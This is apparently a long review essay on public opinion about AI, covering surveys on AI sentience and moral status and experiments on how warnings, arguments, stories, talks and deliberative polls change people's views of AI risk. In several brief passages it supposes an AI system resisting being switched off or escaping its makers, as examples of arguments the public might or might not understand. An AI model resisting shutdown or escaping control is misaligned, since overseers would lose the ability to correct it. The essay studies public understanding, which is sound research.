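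The institute ran another AIMS wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from it. The published answers predate much of the recent growth in chatbot use. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to the Pew survey described in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). The belief that AI is already sentient may have spread since 2024, even though it had not spread before then.

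### What respondents mean by consciousness

Other studies report much higher figures. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites two surveys in which most participants attributed consciousness to ChatGPT. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a study by Scott and others in which a majority attributed at least some consciousness to the language model GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner.

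Even a small probability counts as "at least some". Half of the public respondents in Dreksler's survey gave a probability of 5% or more that a conscious AI already existed. A newspaper could report that half of Americans think AI may be conscious, although most of these respondents thought it unlikely. The AIMS question offered only "yes", "no" and "not sure", so people with a slight suspicion had to choose one of those.

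Many people also understand "conscious" and "sentient" differently from philosophers, who usually treat subjective experience as the core of consciousness. Dreksler's team asked which of eight capacities a being needs in order to be conscious. Among the public, 88% chose self-awareness but only 51% chose subjective experience. For sentience, the figures were 83% and 49%. AI researchers were only slightly more likely than the public to choose subjective experience for consciousness, at 53%. Someone asked whether AI will become conscious may therefore picture a robot that knows it is a robot, which has little to do with whether it can be hurt.

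Lay people separate intelligence from feeling. In the multiple-choice question, 59% of the public said AI was already more likely than not to be intelligent, meaning that it could achieve goals in many different environments. Only 5% said it had emotions, and 6% said it could already feel pleasure or pain. Almost half (47%) thought it never would.

This makes the 2050 forecast harder to interpret. Its definition of subjective experience mentioned both perceiving and feeling, and people could have been thinking mainly of perceiving. When the team asked some of the researchers specifically about AI that can suffer, their median probability for 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience. The two answers are compatible, because a system might see colours without being able to feel pain, but the higher figure is not a forecast of AI that can suffer.

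About 64% of the public said an AI could hold a convincing online chat without subjective experience. But most thought an AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human as a therapist (68%) or a judge (61%), jobs that seem to call for empathy. Fewer of the researchers agreed (43% for a therapist and 33% for a judge).

### Whether using chatbots makes a difference

The evidence on how chatbot use relates to beliefs about AI is mixed. In the AIMS comparison, 64% of the Prolific sample had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample, but a smaller share of the Prolific sample thought sentient AI existed. However, the samples also differed in education, politics and religion, and Pauketat and colleagues couldn't explain most of the gaps in attitudes between them. People who had seen more stories and news about AI tended to have more moral concern for it.

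Dreksler's team found no significant link between how often members of the public used generative AI and when they expected it to have subjective experience. Frequent users were more likely to say that an AI system with subjective experience should have respect, care and legal protection. Among the researchers surveyed, those who used generative AI more often tended to give earlier forecasts, with a median of 2043 for those who used it more than once a day. These findings don't show that talking to a chatbot changes people's views, because people who already see AI as a sort of companion may talk to it more.

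It is also unclear which systems people have in mind. AIMS questions refer to "robots/AIs", and some respondents may think of film robots rather than chatbots. In February 2026, 29% of Americans said chatbots were the first technology they thought of when they thought about AI, while 8% named robots or science fiction (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

### Moral concern and protection

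Dreksler's team asked how people would treat an AI if they were confident that it had subjective experience. Among the public, 55% agreed that it should receive care and protection as pets do, and 48% agreed that the law should protect it from harm. Fewer supported civil and political rights such as voting (36%) or thought it should be free from the control of others (33%). But 77% thought the AI should be accountable for its own actions.

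The team also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. For AI with subjective experience, 43% of the public agreed, compared with 49% for business corporations and 91% for animals. But 22% also agreed for AI *without* subjective experience, which can't be hurt. Some may have misread the question. Others may think something can deserve protection without feeling anything, as many people believe rivers do.

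The public's median threshold for giving an AI any moral consideration was 67% confidence that it had subjective experience. That is higher than their median probability that any such system will exist in 2100, so a typical respondent might not extend moral concern to any machine this century. This would fit the low ranking of AI suffering in Clearer Thinking's list of 16 worries.

Pauketat reports a significant increase in moral concern in AIMS between 2021 and 2023. Support for banning the development of sentient AI also grew, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, not counting people without an opinion. In Dreksler's survey, only 31% of the public wanted governments to ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% were against. Leaving out everyone who was neutral or didn't know raises support to 43%, still well below the 57% that AIMS found on the same platform. Differences in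 question wording probably explain some of the remaining gap.

People may want a ban to protect themselves rather than the AI. In Dreksler's survey, 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. An experiment in the same survey suggests that people also care about the AI's welfare. Respondents imagined working in 2034 for a company whose largest AI model might have subjective experience. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the public's average support for the project was 0.25 if the company had safeguards against painful experiences and −0.70 if it had none. People were responding to a relevant reason, the AI's possible suffering, although a company without safeguards also sounds careless in general.

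Facts about the law can also change some minds. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* cites an experiment in which participants learned that non-humans such as corporations can already be legal persons. Of those who had opposed legal personhood for AI, 16.6% changed their minds.

### Reactions to behaviour, or reasonable doubt

A sceptic could argue that these answers reflect only people's reactions to humanlike behaviour. Dreksler's team found that 48% of the public, compared with 34% of the researchers surveyed, thought an AI's own statements would be very or extremely important in deciding whether it has subjective experience. A chatbot trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any, so its statements are weak evidence that it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that humanlike dialogue isn't sufficient grounds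 for attributing experience to current systems, and suggests treating the dialogue as pretend play. Some users may also be pretending when they call a chatbot sad. Describing language models as companions also affects which mental capacities people attribute to them (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2025).

The belief that a good therapist must have feelings could mislead people in the same way. Someone who holds it and gets excellent advice from a chatbot after a divorce could conclude that the chatbot feels something. The conclusion follows from the belief, but few people who reason this way could say how they know that a good therapist must have feelings.

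However, the sceptic's account fits poorly with some survey findings. AIMS results were flat between 2021 and 2024, and a majority think a machine could chat convincingly without experiencing anything. Experts also have no better test for machine consciousness than lay people do. Most specialists think that current chatbots aren't conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive, and whether any machine could be conscious remains an open question. The 38% of Americans who said in the AIMS survey that they weren't sure whether sentient AI exists therefore gave a reasonable answer.

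That defence justifies people's doubts better than it justifies the dates they predict. Nobody has shown how to derive a date of 2050 from the available evidence, and the researchers who chose that year had no more of a method than the public did. The defence also doesn't cover people who rely on what a chatbot says about its own consciousness. A company can train a chatbot to say that it suffers or to deny it, and people who rely on those statements will change their minds when the company changes what the chatbot is trained to say.

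## Experiments that give people information about AI risks

Polls can show whether people who know more about AI worry about it more or less, but not whether their knowledge causes the difference. Experiments can test this by choosing at random who receives information. If a random half of 2,000 people are sent a warning about AI, the two halves will be much alike in age, politics and everything else, including things nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the warning must have caused the difference.

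Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't ensure that participants are typical of the public or that their new answers are better than their old ones. If a warning raised a participant's estimate of the risk, the experiment would show the same rise whether the participant had followed an argument or become frightened.

### What five headlines change

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the companies responsible. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies that tested whether such talk is a distraction. The studies were preregistered, so the hypotheses and planned analysis were recorded before the data were collected. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February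 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

Participants in three of the four groups read five news headlines, each with a short lead text. One group read warnings about existential risks, another read about immediate harms, and a third read praise for what AI can do. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone across the groups.

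The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every hundred moving up one step while the rest stayed put. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if there were no real effects, three or four tests would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance.

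The studies showed no consistent sign of distraction. In the second study, people who had read the headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction. In the third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher. This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make readers care much less about biased software. But the critics also worry about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, and an experiment on individual readers provides little evidence about those.

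It is harder to tell how the headlines affected people's beliefs about catastrophe, because the clearest effects came from a question that combined what AI will do with what it could do. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thought that AI could design a deadly virus but almost certainly won't would have to give one number for both opinions. Hoes and Gilardi also came to suspect that people were mixing likelihood with impact. If so, someone could have chosen a high number because the outcome sounded terrible, without thinking it more probable. They therefore added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later studies.

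In the third study, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms but about equal in impact if they occurred. This is odd, because a permanent catastrophe for humanity ought to score far higher than biased software. As with the German ratings of "destroys humanity", many people may not have pictured what the words described.

Headlines would not have helped them picture it, because a headline can report that scientists fear losing control of AI but has no room to explain how that would happen. In the first study, the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, which suggests that some readers had become more suspicious of AI in general. This effect was weaker in the third study.

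### Content and wording

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts, which have more room for reasons. They gave Americans packets of excerpts from published articles, mainly to test the common complaint that humanlike phrases such as "how they think" lead readers to overestimate AI. Two packets explained language models and two explained recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films. The two packets on each topic had the same content, but only one used humanlike wording. For example, one said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

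The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured "no effect" for 12 of 13 outcomes, including beliefs about losing control of AI and about its impact on society, and was inconclusive for the other. This reflects well on the readers, because the choice of verb is not evidence of how dangerous a machine is. But the experiment covered only one sitting, and years of exposure to such language might have more effect.

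A fifth packet, labelled "Doomsday", contained excerpts about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single reading session could change people's views, and it did. They assessed the evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Belief that AI is good for society fell, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of 37.

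The result for beliefs about losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the packet was more closely related to this subject than to AI's overall effect on society. One statement was that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. With only 97 readers, the study could easily have missed a modest change. But we would also expect this pattern if the packet mainly worsened people's general opinion of AI.

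The "Doomsday" result is also less certain than the result for wording, because Hou and colleagues compared these readers with their own earlier answers, not with another group. The questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading. If the later questions were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would have seemed to fall even among people who had read nothing. Readers of the four neutral packets answered the same two sets of questions, so subtracting their change from the "Doomsday" readers' change would remove this problem. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more convincing.

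### Asking the same people twice

Comparing people's answers before and after a warning is cheap, and campaigners often do it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about threats to humanity, showed warnings about AI to 500 American and Dutch adults. The ten items included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a 500-word Vox article, and 50 people saw each one. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that people's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before to 20.3% afterwards.

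No control group watched something unrelated, so we can't tell how much of the 6.8-point rise came from the warnings. Participants answered the same question about extinction by AI before and after watching a video on the subject, so they could guess what the researchers hoped to find. Some may have raised their answer to be helpful. The survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has the same weakness.

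The Observatory also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counted awareness as higher for the 40% who added AI to their list or moved it up. But it recorded "no effect" for anyone who moved AI down or dropped it. If people had shuffled their lists at random, this method would still have shown greater awareness.

In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the test with seven new items and 350 Americans. The average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by AI rose after every item. The smallest rise was about 4 points, and the largest was 11 points, after an article in *Time* that called for AI development to be shut down. Estimates tended to rise more after items from trusted outlets, and the Observatory suggested that trust was the reason. That is plausible, but the items also differed in length, speaker and argument. Commenters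 on Otto's summary had the same difficulty explaining why the CNN video had been especially effective. One credited Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the video was an interview with a documentary filmmaker, and that an article mainly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect.

The lists people made before seeing anything may be the most useful part of this work. About 7% named AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023, after ChatGPT became famous. The Observatory's later post *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* used a sample of 300. The samples came from Prolific, where people are more liberal and better educated than Americans overall, so the percentages may be wrong even if the rise is real. The label "aware" is also misleading, because it would include someone who wrote "robots" after watching *The Terminator* but not someone who has studied the arguments and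 considers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous.

Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds gives even weaker evidence. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. They had to remember how concerned they had been before, and they may have said "more" out of politeness to the people trying to inform them.

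### An argument about music

Researchers can test whether people respond to reasons or to alarm by giving some of them an argument that provides no reason for alarm. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a rare attempt to do this. The group surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

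Ten of the arguments were real, such as the argument that AI could become like a second, more capable species. The eleventh had the same introduction, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it came third from last at raising their estimates. So when they gave a number, participants may have noticed that music has little to do with extinction, although their ratings didn't show it. But AI Impacts calls this a "small and scrappy poll", and only about 45 people can have read each argument. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. For a typical argument, that is about nine people raising their estimates and seven lowering them. A ranking based on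 such small numbers could look quite different if someone ran the survey again.

Some of the changes in people's estimates were probably accidental. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates much more often, in both directions, than those who typed a number or pressed a button, and it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. The format also affected the estimates people gave before reading any argument. Those who chose from buttons gave substantially lower estimates, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable.

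For the real arguments, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. In the first round, when AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Someone who had already heard that AI might be dangerous, but was reading the objections for the first time, would have good reason to become less worried. One commenter found the reversal embarrassing for humanity, which it would be if the counterarguments were weak.

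The argument that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, raised estimates least of all, although campaigners use it constantly. The same commenter suggested that people who had given a higher figure were moving towards the experts' figure. Someone who starts at 25% and learns that experts say 5% is responding sensibly to the evidence by lowering their estimate, though a campaigner would count that as a failure.

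### One victim or many

Stories can make a risk easier to picture without strengthening the argument for it. Tabi Ward led an experiment on this for an honours thesis, with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

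Concern rose after every kind of story, but it ended slightly higher among people who had read about a single victim than among those who had read statistics. The difference was 0.06 points, and values from about 0.01 to 0.11 would fit the data. This is a small difference, but a little troubling, because statistics are better evidence of how large a risk is than one person's misfortune. Readers may, however, learn more from a single victim's story about how bad the harm is for the person who suffers it.

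Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to vividness, because people found the stories about individuals more vivid. However, in a caption in their summary, they describe these stories as *less* vivid. In the published estimates, reading statistics lowered concern by 0.04 points through its effect on vividness. This supports the main text, because if vividness increases concern, the statistical stories must have been less vivid. The caption could be right only if vividness reduced concern, which would contradict their explanation. The caption also numbers the two kinds of story differently from the analysis, so it is probably a labelling mistake, but only the original ratings can confirm this.

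Even if the caption is wrong, the evidence that vividness explains the effect is indirect. Ward and colleagues did not randomize how vivid readers found the stories, and readers may call a story vivid because it alarmed them. A better test would add sensory detail to the statistical version and measure whether concern rises to match that produced by the story.

The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others drew on news reports. So people can find an invented harm more compelling than real ones if it happens to a specific person. This gives no reason to trust the level of concern that such a story produces.

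### What would make people act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI risks would make them act. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, a participant saw four random messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take an action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

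This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages that they might otherwise have all rated "important". But it shows only how the messages compare with each other. A participant who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages would still have to name a worst one in every round, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The study also lacked a group that saw no messages, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted anyway.

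Each theme's score also depends on just three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A better or worse message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

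Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction fails to move people because it is abstract and remote. But it also differs from job loss in other ways, including how likely people think it is. Their focus groups also cast some doubt on the success of the messages about jobs, because participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Picking a message in a survey also doesn't show that someone would write to a member of Congress.

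None of this measures understanding. Colin might be able to explain exactly why an AI system might resist being switched off and still choose a message about jobs, because his firm has started testing driverless vans. His neighbour might choose a message about extinction after misreading it as a warning about drones, and would still be the better prospect for a campaign.

The results also complicate the theory that people dismiss reminders of death. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, so they can't simply have ignored the message. They might still have preferred to sign a petition about something else.

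### Dates and details

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave groups of Americans different dates for the arrival of human-level AI that could threaten jobs from nursing to software engineering. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that 2,440 adults took part in March 2024, and that the earliest date was 2026 and the latest was 36 years away. If a closer threat feels more real, people who read the earliest date should have been the most alarmed.

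Participants who read dates for the arrival of automation weren't significantly more alarmed and didn't demand new policies, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". But the dates also did little to change when participants expected automation to affect them, and many probably didn't believe what they had read. The experiment therefore shows that it is hard to convince people of a near date, but gives less evidence of how they would feel if they were convinced.

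More specific descriptions can also lower ratings. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) reports that technology students gave an average rating of 3.70 to risks that the survey named outright, such as threats to privacy, but 3.10 to risks embedded in realistic scenarios. For privacy, the rating fell from 3.98 to 3.14 in a scenario about a smart home. The researchers took this as a sign that students fail to recognise risks in practice. Another explanation is that a smart home is only one of many ways to lose one's privacy, so it should worry people less than all of them together. Students who committed the conjunction fallacy would have tended to rate the smart home scenario higher than the general risk.

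The most thorough recent experiments on concrete stories concern topics other than AI risks. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in an imagined future. Users answer questions about their circumstances, and the system writes an opening and suggests continuations as they type. In one study of 1,007 people, some wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. Others read a prepared story about a girl whose cancer was cured, or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. A second study, with 894 people, used a scenario about a cyberattack on satellites.

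People who wrote about themselves felt closer to the issue than those who read a prepared story, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second. A gap of that size puts the average writer above roughly 64% of the readers. The effect on policy views varied much more, from 0.16 standard deviations for science funding to 0.54 for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. In the science funding study, the stories hardly changed the policy views of people who knew the subject better. If the same applies to AI, a personal story might change more minds about losing control of AI than about losing a job.

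Participants' comments show that detail can work in two quite different ways. Some people writing about the satellite attack discovered that card payments and phone navigation depend on satellites, so they learned of a real way the attack could affect their own lives. In support theory, this would count as filling in a forgotten possibility. Others complained that the story showed the disruption without explaining how the attack had caused it. They could picture the consequences vividly but had no better idea of whether to expect them.

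Some people also objected to the details. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason both for praising the science story and for criticising it. One participant in the other study called the scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The satellite stories attracted more such complaints but had the larger effect on policy views, so a story can influence readers even when they doubt a detail. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could make a manufactured risk feel as close as a real one.

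These experiments can't isolate the effect of detail, because the personal and prepared stories also differed in author, plot and the effort they required. The experiments also didn't collect probability estimates. Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to concrete AI scenarios, but each scenario described a different failure, and no catastrophe appeared in both a longer and a shorter version.

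No published experiment seems to have done that, or to have tested how members of the public respond to a long narrative such as *AI 2027*. Trippenbach and colleagues say that readers find *AI 2027* unrealistic, but their test used only short messages. It is therefore unknown whether readers would think losing control of AI more likely after a full account of how it happens than after a single sentence. The conjunction fallacy suggests that they would, but the complaints about the 14-month wait suggest that some readers would find a step they didn't believe and dismiss the rest.

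### Whether the readers understood

Hardly any of these researchers tested whether people had understood what they read. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including belief in conspiracies and willingness to sign a petition, but not comprehension. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, which shows only whether they thought they did.

Hou and colleagues tested participants' understanding with nine questions about the articles and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right, which removed 85 of the 900 participants. They excluded more readers of the plainly worded packet about language models (38 of 200) than of the humanlike version (25 of 200). The difference may be chance, but it might also mean that wording such as "the mechanisms behind them" is harder to take in than "how they think". If so, humanlike language could help people follow a text even though it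 doesn't change their opinions. Hou and colleagues used the scores only to exclude people, so they didn't examine whether those who understood the "Doomsday" packet best changed their minds the most.

Remembering an article is also easier than understanding its argument. Colin could correctly answer that, according to the article, an AI system might resist being switched off, but be unable to explain why. A better test would give him a new case, such as a system whose only goal is to be switched off at midnight, and ask whether it might resist being switched off at noon. He would have to see that it might, if being off at noon would prevent it from being switched off at midnight.

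A researcher could combine such a question with two versions of one catastrophe story, equally long and equally frightening. One version would leave out an essential step, how the AI system was able to escape from its makers. Readers who were following the argument should find that version less convincing.

Such an experiment would also have to treat a lower estimate as a possible success. Someone who puts the risk at 40% because a film frightened them might read a careful account, see how many things must go wrong in turn, and lower their estimate to 10%. The Existential Risk Observatory's method would record no effect on that reader.

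## What changes when people hear arguments and discuss them

People at a public event can question what they hear, unlike people who read a headline or a short argument. They can spend an hour or a day on the subject, hear objections and ask about anything they don't understand. This should help them understand a scenario, but it also gives a persuasive speaker more time to win them over.

### A book talk at Harvard

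On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin had gathered objections beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human data, and so may be better able to understand what people want than earlier kinds of AI.

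In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers of 89 audience members who responded both before and after the event. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints of the ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

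The mean measures how much opinion moved better than the median does. Because people chose from only seven ranges, the median can only stay the same or jump, by at least 20 points in the middle of the scale. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
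|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.) People who had heard only a little also gained the most confidence. Their average rose by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 across the whole audience (from 2.72 to 3.02).

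### Learning or persuasion

Kestin and Soares think the audience was learning. People who know little about a subject have the most to learn, and experts who have heard the arguments before have no reason to change their estimates. They also point out that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign of greater clarity.

But a skilled speaker with a weak case could produce the same pattern, because newcomers know the fewest objections, and could also leave them more confident. Specialists' estimates run from zero to 99%, so an hour of learning could reasonably leave a newcomer less sure than before.

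The learning account doesn't easily explain one result. Before the event, newcomers gave much the same estimates as people who knew the subject well, so there was no difference for learning to remove. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher than those of the people who knew more. The account could still be right if newcomers started near 50% because they had no idea what to say, and had reasons only for their later estimates. The survey recorded only the estimates, so it can't show whether that happened.

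Only two experts lowered their answers, which is too few to settle the matter. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to raise or lower them, two people would both lower theirs one time in four.

When AI Impacts printed counterarguments below its arguments, three times as many readers lowered their estimates as raised them. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but estimates there rose. They may have risen because Soares was there to answer the objections and no second speaker argued the opposite case, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

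Like the Existential Risk Observatory's tests, the event had no control group, and some of the rise may reflect respondents' wish to please. The speaker also co-wrote the paper. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were less likely to answer the second, the average rise is too large.

Even the gradient in the table is open to doubt, because Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had heard "before today" only after the event. People who had just been surprised by an argument might decide that they had known little, and they are also the most likely to change their estimates.

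The audience was also atypical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of respondents to a national poll in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

A fairer test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or an equally able speaker who thinks the danger is exaggerated. If newcomers who heard the sceptic lowered their estimates and gained just as much confidence, the changes would depend more on the speaker than on the subject.

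The nearest thing to such a test is a public debate held in Toronto on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Global Nerdy reports that a clear majority of the audience sided with Tegmark and Bengio at the start, but that their opponents had gained 4% of the vote by the end. So opinion moved slightly towards less worry when people heard both sides. However, this was a different audience, answering a yes-or-no question nearly three years earlier.

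People who watched the debate disagreed about who had argued better. The post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* describes LeCun and Mitchell's arguments as far weaker than the other side's, but one viewer who replied to it thought they had made the best points. A researcher who wanted to know whether the audience had responded to good reasons would first have to decide which side had argued better.

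### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll avoids several of the problems with the Harvard survey. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) describe the steps in *DeliberationBench*. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced reading material. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, put questions to experts who disagree with each other, and then take the survey again. In the best versions, a control group takes both surveys without discussing the issue, which shows how much opinion would have moved anyway.

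Researchers in Norway held online discussions in June and September 2022. They invited 24,001 people drawn at random from the population, and 207 took part. Some discussed AI in public services, while the others discussed capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Each group read about its topic in advance and then spent five hours in discussions run by an automated moderator. Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* describes the three uses of AI that participants discussed. AI could predict how long people will be on sick leave, to help officials decide whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work. It could also help decide where refugees settle and which prisoners get parole.

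Participants rated their support for each use from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 5 means "support somewhat".

| Use of AI | AI group, before and after | Carbon group, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.1 | +0.85 |
| Settling refugees | 4.3 → 5.2 | 4.2 → 4.3 | +0.94 |
| Parole | 3.6 → 4.5 | 3.5 → 3.4 | +1.00 |

These figures come from the online supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). (One of its tables appears to swap the labels for refugees and parole. The effects above follow the averages in another table, and all three are close to one point whichever way round they go.)

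That is a large shift for one day. The average participant went from leaning against AI in parole decisions to leaning in favour of it. The carbon group also spent the day in discussion with strangers and experts, so a pleasant experience can't explain the difference.

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) connects the rise in support to what people learned about the concrete uses. That is plausible, but the study asked people how much they thought they knew and didn't test their knowledge. Compared with the carbon group, self-rated knowledge rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale for AI, and by about 0.5 for how the authorities currently settle refugees and choose people for sick-leave meetings.

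People were invited at random, but fewer than one in a hundred took part. Of the participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of those who didn't take part. Reweighting by age, gender and county left the results essentially unchanged, but it couldn't correct for education or for an interest in spending a day discussing public policy.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a larger poll that Stanford ran in the United States in October 2025. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants considered the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing, and discussed what the companies that build and use these systems should be liable for. A percentage based on 52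 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the poll could easily miss a modest difference between Coloradans and other Americans.

Other polls have covered chatbots and AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum, run with Meta, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed questions such as whether chatbots should seem human. Participants viewed AI's impact more positively afterwards, especially those who had been unfamiliar with AI. In November 2025, 503 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that they preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before it became final.

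Attaching a condition like that is a good sign, because the feature it requires would make the system safer. Still, Meta helped organise both forums and sells the kind of product they discussed. Outside groups vetted the reading material for the forum on agents, which helps, but a sponsor can still choose a question that suits it.

Deliberation made people more positive about AI in Norway and in Meta's forum, while the Harvard talk made its audience more worried. These results are compatible, because a person can learn both that software is useful for arranging sick-leave meetings and that a superintelligent system might be impossible to control. Together, they show that whether information about AI raises or lowers concern depends on what it is about and who presents it.

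### Whether the discussion itself matters

A deliberative poll combines reading, experts and conversation, so a change in opinion could come from any of them. Hewitt and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate them. In it, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals taken from four earlier deliberative polls, and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

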